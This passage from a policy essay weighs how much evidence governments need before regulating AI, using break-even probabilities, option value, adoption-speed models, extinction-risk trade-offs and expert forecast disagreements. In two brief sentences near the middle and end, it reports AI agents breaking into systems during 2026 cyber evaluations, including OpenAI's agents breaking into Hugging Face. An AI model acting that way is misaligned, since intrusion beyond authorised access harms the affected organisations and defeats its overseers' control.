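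The two standards differ most over modest measures. A duty to report serious incidents to the government is a small commitment, so it could pass the first test on fairly limited evidence. But it would still be a new kind of rule, so it would seem to fail Casado's test until the marginal risk was clear.

Casper and colleagues reply that if a government demands strong evidence before it requires companies to share information, it may get less of it. Suppose a legislature rejects a duty to report AI incidents because it has no evidence of serious ones. Companies then keep their incidents to themselves, and a year later the legislature still has no evidence.

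They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers can easily count how often a model insults a group of people, but the subtler associations that remain after training has removed the insults are much harder to measure. Technology companies also do or fund much of the research. Policymakers who simply follow the available evidence will therefore give too little attention to problems that are hard to study or embarrassing to the companies.

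Criminal law deals with a similar problem by using different standards of evidence for different steps. Police need much less evidence to get a search warrant than prosecutors need for a conviction, since a search is often how investigators find the evidence. But a warrant still requires some grounds, because searches burden innocent people, and a reporting duty should likewise be based on some plausible harm.

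Casado could answer that governments can learn about marginal risk without new rules, by funding research and testing models themselves. Britain's AISI has produced a good deal of evidence this way. But testing an unreleased model, or learning about an incident inside a company, is much harder without the company's agreement.

### The tobacco and fossil fuel precedents

Casper and colleagues support their argument with historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047, remove the subject from each, and invite the reader to guess which is which. They describe the same pattern in the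 debates over acid rain and the ozone layer, where industry paid for or promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then cited the doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The guessing game is clever, but it can't show whether AI is a false alarm or a real danger, because people would use much the same words to dismiss either one.

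The tobacco case also differs from AI because the evidence of harm already met a high standard by 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so an honest official applying the rule that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues propose could have regulated cigarettes the next year. The failure was in refusing to accept strong evidence, not in asking for it. No such body of evidence exists yet for the most severe AI risks, and researchers without a commercial stake disagree about how large those risks are. Tobacco is therefore a good reason to be suspicious of industry-funded research, but a weaker reason to lower the standard of proof.

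Fossil fuels are a better precedent for Casper and colleagues' argument. Early researchers on global warming and the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to look for it. Much of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so by the time a government has seen enough damage to be certain, it can no longer prevent considerable further damage. Some AI decisions are similarly hard to reverse, above all publishing a dangerous model's weights. But climate physics, like the physics of nuclear explosions, is much better understood than AI.

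Interests also affect who asks for more proof. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 proposal didn't disclose in it that they had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI firms. A note added in October of that year said only that several of them had unlisted affiliations. They should have disclosed these ties, although the omission doesn't make their argument wrong. Casado was more open about his interest. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias" and that he should be a voice in the debate without driving it. Amodei also has a commercial interest, and he is asking for more regulation.

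*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test of the comparison with tobacco. It examines 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information related to AI, to see whether companies gain control over regulators by swamping them with technical information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper concludes that there is little sign of this kind of capture through comments alone.

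That is mildly reassuring, but the study counts citations and doesn't measure their influence on the final rules. It also leaves out reports that commenters attached. The low count for businesses is as consistent with secrecy as with good behaviour, because a company that keeps its best data to itself would cite little. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of comments on US tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or lacked peer review. It would be useful to know whether the quality of sources differs in the same way for AI.

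### Where the camps agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

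This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024. Both groups would ask for strong evidence before a ban and much less before a reporting requirement, and both want governments to help produce more evidence. Casado's position differs more, because his test makes no exception for rules meant to measure the risk.

Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible", which seems fair for a registration form. But Amodei's complaint about wasted compliance effort also concerns this kind of requirement. The distinction between process rules and substantive ones is also not always clear. If a company must get an independent assessment before it releases a model, and only three firms can do one, the rule may delay the release by months.

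Reversibility may be a better guide than the type of rule. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) includes it among the factors that should determine how much evidence an assessor requires, along with the severity of a mistake, the people it would affect and the alternatives available. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, the paper suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each. For example, if a hospital can't tell whether its diagnostic system fails because of old scanners or unusual patients, having a doctor check the results makes sense either way.

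*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their controls. Few people in this dispute would object. But the advice works only if governments can revise their rules quickly, because a revision that takes 18 months will face the same lag as the original law.

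The hardest case is when a harm would be severe and permanent but the evidence for it is thin, as with an open-weight model that might help novices make a biological weapon. A rule against publishing the weights is substantive, so both camps have reason to ask for strong evidence first. Yet a government could lift a six-month hold on publication at any time, while nobody could take back the weights once they were published. If "highly committal" means hard to undo, the hold is less committal than allowing publication, provided it actually ends after six months.

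## Acting now or waiting to learn more

Withholding a model's weights for six months delays beneficial uses even if the model turns out to be safe, and publishing them too early can cause harm if it doesn't. Officials can weigh these risks with little evidence if they are willing to estimate the probability of harm. Experts often disagree about that probability, and some methods don't require it, but even a rough estimate helps officials judge when to act and when to wait.

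### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C. The event it guards against would cause a loss of L, and the measure would avert a share e of that loss. If the event has probability p, the measure saves p × e × L on average, so it pays if

p > C / (e × L)

In an invented example, a government could spend $10 billion on protecting hospitals and power companies against a large AI-assisted attack. The attack would cost $200 billion without the protection and half that with it. The spending breaks even if the probability of an attack is 10 / (0.5 × 200), or 10 per cent. Officials who are sure that the probability is between 15 and 40 per cent don't need to agree on the exact figure, because the protection is worth its cost across the whole range.

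AI models then improve, and the same attack would do ten times as much damage. If the protection still costs $10 billion, the break-even probability falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If the protection also costs ten times as much, the break-even probability stays at 10 per cent, and the case for acting is no stronger than before.

Higher stakes favour action only if losses grow faster than the money spent and benefits given up to prevent them, which depends on the measure. Replacing a hospital's old software doesn't get much more expensive when attackers have better models, but banning a better model means giving up more benefits. Growing capability should therefore strengthen the case for defences more reliably than the case for bans. The share of losses that a measure averts can also fall. If foreign developers start publishing equivalent models, a national ban might avert 5 per cent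 of the loss instead of 50, which would cancel a tenfold rise in the loss.

### What better evidence is worth

A government can use the same figures to calculate how much it should be willing to pay to find out whether the attack is coming. At a probability of 10 per cent, the original measure breaks even, so acting and not acting are equally good on average. Suppose a study could settle the question for certain. Nine times in ten it would show that there is no threat, and the government would spend nothing on the measure. One time in ten it would show that the attack is coming, and the government would spend $10 billion to avert $100 billion of losses, a gain of $90 billion. The average gain is $9 billion, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the study.

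| Invented case, with e = 0.5 and p = 10% | Cost C | Loss L | Break-even probability | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10 billion | $200 billion | 10% | $9 billion |
| Only the loss grows | $10 billion | $2,000 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Both grow | $100 billion | $2,000 billion | 10% | $90 billion |
| Only the cost grows | $100 billion | $200 billion | 100% | Nothing |

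The second row shows that evidence doesn't always become more valuable when the stakes rise. With a loss of $2,000 billion, the government should act even without the study. The study can only save it $10 billion in the nine cases out of ten where the measure is unnecessary, so it is worth $9 billion, as before. In the last row, the measure would just break even if the attack were certain, so learning more can't improve the decision. In general, perfect information is worth the smaller of p × (eL − C), the government's average loss from never acting, and (1 − p) × C, the average amount it would waste by always acting.

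Evidence is therefore most valuable when the decision is close and either mistake would have serious consequences. Many proposed restrictions on frontier models fit this description fairly well, but cheap security improvements fit it poorly. Real studies are imperfect, so they are worth less than the table suggests.

### Why waiting can pay

The break-even formula compares acting now with never acting, but governments can usually also wait. In a 1974 paper on the development of natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters when a choice is irreversible. Someone who expects to learn more about what a valley is worth should be slower to flood it, even if they don't mind taking risks, because flooding it makes the later knowledge useless. The value of keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value.

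Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is harmful, in which case publication brings a loss of 50 that nobody can stop. Otherwise, it brings a benefit of 10. Publishing now is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), so it looks worthwhile.

But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 8. The developer would then publish only if the model were safe, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. Waiting is better than publishing now, even though publishing now is better than never publishing. The whole advantage comes from learning, since publishing after a year in which nobody learned anything would be worth only 2.2.

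If the test never blocks a safe model, it needs to catch only a little over a third of harmful ones for waiting to be better than publishing now. Waiting stops being worthwhile if the year's delay reduces the benefit of 10 by more than about 5.6.

Releasing now can become the better choice if the developer can recall the model. Suppose the developer hosts the model instead of publishing its weights, and can withdraw it quickly enough to limit the harm to 10. Releasing it now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8, which is more than the 7.2 from waiting. So with the same 10 per cent chance of harm, it can make sense to hold back open weights but release a hosted model at once.

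Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should find the case for radical efforts to keep options open overwhelmingly strong. The example suggests a more modest conclusion, because keeping options open means giving something up. Being able to recall the model raises the value of the best choice from 7.2 to 8, so it is worth giving up at most 0.8 to have that ability. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 50, though, publishing without a reliable test could not be justified, and an easy way to recall a model would be very valuable if testing was poor.

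### When a faster technology calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes a future disaster less likely.

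A sector should switch to the new technology once a year's gain from it exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of getting stuck, times what a stuck sector would lose. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. Half the sectors using the technology would get stuck. Multiplying the three gives 0.5 per cent in the first year, so a sector should switch only if its possible loss is less than 200 times that year's gain. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent, so a sector can accept a possible loss of up to about 475 times the year's gain.

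Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In the paper's example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and full adoption takes about 40 years. By the paper's formula, only about 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after the first 20 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, society surprisingly adopts it later, with full adoption taking almost 60 years. One reason is that the potential damage grows with the technology's capability. The other is that a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future.

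In the model, faster growth calls for slower adoption only in sectors where the damage from a disaster would exceed the value of what the technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption, so the model doesn't show that rapid progress is always a reason to slow down. Faster growth could be a reason to adopt a tool that drafts advertising copy sooner and a system that runs a power grid later.

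The 60-year figure is also sensitive to the discount rate. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, only slightly more than the 3.8 per cent at which the faster technology grows. Because the damage is permanent and grows almost as fast as society discounts it, the discounted total is about 500 times the first year's damage, compared with about 71 times for the slower technology. If the discount rate is 5 per cent and everything else stays the same, their formula reverses the order, with full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and about 32 for the faster one.

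Their conclusion about private firms is more robust because it holds at any discount rate. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts the technology too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order, but the government would need detailed information about the damage in each. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order. They also propose a "regulatory sandbox," in which sectors with little potential for harm choose freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. This can improve the order, and the government only has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

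### Learning about harms through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In that case, wider use makes discovery more likely.

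In his model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in the first of two periods, sees whether any harm appears, and then decides again for the second. In an example with invented figures, AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 25 per cent chance that it also does damage of 42 in each period, for a net loss of 32. Using it for one period therefore loses 0.5 on average. If AI is harmful, full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal it, and adoption by half the economy has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. The table gives the average total over both periods, without discounting.

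| Choice in the first period | If adoption can be reversed | If adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt everywhere at once | 7 | −1 |
| Adopt in half of the economy, and everywhere later if no harm appears | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Wait for a laboratory test that finds half of all harms | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If adoption can be reversed, the planner should adopt everywhere at once, despite expecting a small loss in the first period. AI has a three-in-four chance of proving harmless and bringing 10 in the second period, and otherwise the planner stops using it. Someone mildly pessimistic about AI should therefore adopt it faster because of what they will learn from using it.

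If adoption can't be reversed, adopting everywhere at once is the worst option, and starting with half of the economy is better than never starting. Gans finds that an optimistic planner should then slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little to learn. If a laboratory test is available, the planner in the example should wait for it. Even a test that misses half of all harms is better than irreversible partial adoption, though much worse than reversible full adoption.

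The right policy depends on which harms people can discover without widespread use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess outside real markets. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes a convincing essay, but not how a generation of pupils will study once they all have chatbots. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while they can still be limited.

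This argument is persuasive for schools, where one district can try a tool while another doesn't. It is less persuasive when harms appear slowly, because every school may have permanently adopted the tool before anyone can measure its lasting effects on pupils. Learning through use also requires someone to report the harm.

Learning through harm fails completely when a catastrophe leaves nobody able to learn from it. The 2026 break-ins during cyber evaluations also make learning through tests harder to distinguish from learning through harm, since some of the harm occurred during the tests.

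Gans also looks at spending that reduces the damage, such as better cybersecurity, education and social insurance. Such spending makes learning through use safer, but also less valuable because there is less harm to avoid. A government that has already prepared well has less need to rush or delay adoption.

### Limits on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about its technology both by waiting and by scaling it up, which can't be undone. The firm in the model knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

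They show that the regulator can do well with a simple rule. At each point, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further, though the firm may go slower. The regulator moves the limit as evidence comes in. For a hosted model, the limit might be 10,000 users in the first month and a million in the second, unless serious incidents occur.

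The rule works because the firm likes risk more than society does. If the firm still chooses to stay below the limit, it probably knows something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the risk-loving preferences they consider. The rule is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to abandon, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

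In a later extension of the model, slowing down also gives people time to make the technology safer. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the danger, as when a software company uses the months before an AI model's release to fix flaws.

However, the theorem gives only the form of the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. A regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to set any limit. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't cover a foreign rival that ignores the limit. A gradual limit on users also wouldn't work for open-weight models, which become available to everyone at once.

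### How much risk growth is worth

In the models discussed so far, society survives the harm. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that would make people much richer but might cause human extinction. In the example, the AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of use brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and the only decision is how long to keep using it.

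Jones compares AI's benefits with its extinction risk in units of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent of consumption, so people should continue. If the chance of extinction were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent and they should stop at once. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent a year.

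As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so at some point they should stop even if the risk stays at 1 per cent. When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

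| Relative risk aversion | Years of use at 1% risk a year | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In Jones's results, the optimal chance of extinction falls from 33 per cent to 4 per cent when one number that economists can't measure precisely is changed. Jones describes his 1 and 2 per cent risks as completely made up, and Stanford GSB's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024) reports that he doesn't regard his results as predictions or advice. The table is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether to continue, because one thinks being 55 times richer would be wonderful and the other thinks it would be only slightly better than being twice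 as rich.

Jones finds one important exception to the caution in the lower rows. If AI also cures diseases, it saves lives as well as risking them, and lives, unlike extra consumption, don't become less valuable as people get richer. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying from disease each year might accept a 1 per cent risk from an AI that removed it. But this counts only people alive now, and extinction, unlike an untreated disease, would also prevent all future lives.

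Jones's basic model is also too simple, because people can only use the AI or give up all growth. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds growth without advanced AI and pauses in which people work on safety. It finds that this other growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. If the economy would grow by 2 per cent anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points, and the break-even risk falls to roughly 1.3 per cent a year.

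Growth could affect the risk too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models in which societies put more weight on safety as they get richer. In one, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth can reduce the total risk because a society becomes rich enough to protect itself sooner. That might be true of asteroid defence, which mostly takes money. It seems less likely if the growth comes from the same AI systems that cause the risk.

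### How much to spend on safety

A government that doesn't intend to stop AI can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

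None of this depends on caring about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise find in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to reduce catastrophic risks.

How much more to spend depends on what the spending achieves, which is much harder to estimate than the value of a life. In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of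 the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with his own value of life, $10 million. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 per cent a year comes to about $134,000 over ten years, while a reduction in risk of 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 (0.33 per cent of $10 million). The March 2025 version appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. If both cover ten years, the first dollar buys less than 50 cents' worth of safety in the baseline case, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably much too high too.

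The simpler argument about the value of life still holds despite this problem, and it can be applied using only the break-even formula. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the spending must remove about 8.5 per cent of it. On Jones's baseline assumption, it would remove only about 3 per cent of the risk, so it wouldn't be worthwhile.

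But his assumption about effectiveness isn't based on data, and the first few billion dollars may achieve far more per dollar than the average. Officials can estimate the cost of a specific measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A government would do better to assess such measures one at a time than to choose a share of GDP and then look for ways to spend it.

The Covid comparison also makes the case for AI spending look stronger than it is in one respect. During the pandemic, officials could count the deaths every day, whereas the figures for AI come from judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His own figure of 1 per cent is more cautious, but nobody can check either number against past cases.

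### What false alarms cost

A government that acts on low probabilities will usually turn out to have acted unnecessarily. If it responds to 20 separate threats that each have a 15 per cent chance of being real, about 17 will be false alarms. Responding to all 20 was still right if the break-even probability is 10 per cent. But there is about a 20 per cent chance that the first ten will all be false alarms, and voters may have lost patience by then.

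Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem when danger is rare. Suppose ten models in every thousand are dangerous. A test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe models. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8 per cent, are dangerous. A ministry with a break-even probability of 10 per cent shouldn't restrict a model on that evidence alone. If the model also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 45 per cent. A quick second test is worth running before an expensive restriction if the model stays under control in the meantime.

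Besides wasting the money spent on the measure, a false alarm can make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Suppose each false alarm does $5 billion of damage to a government's credibility. In the original example, where $10 billion averts half of a $200 billion loss, this raises the break-even probability from 10 to about 14 per cent. The increase is modest, but it would matter more for an agency that issues warnings often. Failing to prevent a disaster would also damage the government's credibility, which lowers the threshold again.

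Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, worries that a temporary stall in AI progress could have a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect: policymakers might conclude that earlier warnings were wrong and stop trusting the people who gave them. During the stall, chips would keep getting cheaper and more organisations would adopt AI, so progress could resume very quickly while governments weren't paying attention. He offers no data on how much false alarms reduce trust, and progress hasn't stalled since he wrote. But his advice that advocates should hedge their predictions makes sense even without a stall.

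In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo argued in June 2026 that, in hindsight, the letter was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This is a fair point about what a pause would have delayed, but it is weaker evidence about whether the letter was reasonable at the time, since a 10 per cent risk of disaster would result in no disaster nine times in ten. They also made this judgement a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the damage was far from catastrophic.

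Legal risk can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after lawsuits raised the liability risk for companies that supplied polymers for them. The fall in patents doesn't measure the effect on health, and some of the missing products may have been ones that patients were better off without. Still, the risk to suppliers seems to have held back the development of implants, and patients could not know which ones they had missed. If a government made AI developers liable for a danger that never appeared, it could discourage useful products in the same way.

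Officials can make false alarms less damaging by saying in advance how likely they think the danger is. Few people stop trusting a forecaster who gave a 15 per cent chance of rain on a day that stayed dry. A minister who declares a model dangerous and turns out to be wrong will find it much harder to show that the decision to act was justified.

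## Choosing when experts disagree about the probabilities

Experts disagree so much about the probability of the most severe AI harms that officials may not know whether it is above or below the break-even point.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put that chance at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress, and the next few years should settle some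 of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower.

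Experts' estimates also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, who, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When researchers were asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many of the survey's answers are rough impressions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so.

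Even surveys of experts about the next few years are hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85 per cent. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw no more than a one in four chance of a much smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2031. The two results are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, or if many of the losses come from gradual harms such as unemployment.

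### Whether the probability means anything

In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first remark but accept the second. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write, "The whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

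AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases and no reliable theory. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones.

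Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not a reason to trust someone's judgement about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, reliably showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

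These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores almost equally, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either method. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. So with a lot of work, researchers could find out who exaggerates rare dangers in general. They still wouldn't know whether someone who is good at forecasting floods and bank failures is also good at forecasting AI catastrophes.

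The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid estimating probabilities, because every choice implies an estimate. If a measure is worth adopting whenever the probability of an attack is above 10 per cent, a government that rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter adds that the probability of doom matters only in relation to specific decisions, which is a good reason to ask what probability would change a decision before asking for an estimate.

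Narayanan and Kapoor also make judgements about the size of the risk. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can be confident of this if the forecasts are so unreliable. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15 per cent, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015 per cent.

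But the reply about implied estimates works only against people who choose by average outcomes. A government can also use a rule that doesn't require probabilities, and then we can't infer from its choice how likely it thinks the danger is.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument about legitimacy in their 2025 essay. They say that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This counts against compulsory licences much more than against public spending on defences. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a government that allows a dangerous technology also exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject.

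### Four rules for the same choice

Suppose a government doesn't know whether advanced AI will be benign or dangerous. It can have no rules, require a strict licence for every advanced model, or give itself standby powers, which are legal powers that it uses only if a stated condition is met. The payoffs in the first two columns are invented.

| Option | Benign world | Dangerous world | Average at a 1% chance of danger | Worst result | Largest regret |
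|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −100 | 95 |
| Standby powers | 9 | −20 | 8.71 | −20 | 15 |
| Strict licensing | −10 | −5 | −9.95 | −10 | 20 |

A government that maximises expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, narrowly prefers no rules when the chance of danger is 1 per cent. It switches to standby powers above about 1.2 per cent, and to strict licensing only above about 56 per cent. This rule assumes that the probabilities are meaningful and that a loss twice as large is twice as bad.

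The worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is strict licensing, whose worst result is −10. A government following this rule would choose licensing even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, so the rule makes sense only if nobody can say anything useful about the probabilities, or if a bad enough result is unacceptable however unlikely it is.

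An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and that of the best option in the same world. In the dangerous world, having no rules scores −100 and licensing, the best option, scores −5, so the regret from having no rules is 95. Under the least-regret rule, policymakers choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is standby powers. The rule suits officials who expect others to judge them with hindsight.

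The rule's weakness is that adding an option nobody wants can change which option it recommends. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide halt to AI development, with payoffs of −100 in the benign world and 5 in the dangerous one. The halt's largest regret is 110, so no government following the rule would choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of standby powers to 25, while that of licensing stays at 20, so under the rule the government should now switch to licensing. That seems absurd, and it gives lobbyists a reason to add extreme proposals to the list.

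A fourth approach sets a minimum acceptable result for each world. If voters insist on some gain in the benign world and won't accept a loss of more than 25 in the dangerous one, only standby powers qualify. This is easy to explain to the public, but the choice depends on where officials set the minimums.

Experts can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the odds. In the table, someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent both prefer standby powers on average. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent would prefer no rules but expects to lose only 0.9 by accepting standby powers, whereas the person at 20 per cent expects to lose 15.2 if the government has no rules. Standby powers are therefore a natural compromise, as long as the loss from them in the benign world is only 1. A sceptic who expects governments to misuse such powers would put that loss higher.

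Experts who agreed about the probabilities could still disagree about policy. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents put the risk of the worst outcomes at 10 per cent or more. Yet 34 per cent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI development went faster, and another 34 per cent said they would be if it went slower.

### The precautionary principle

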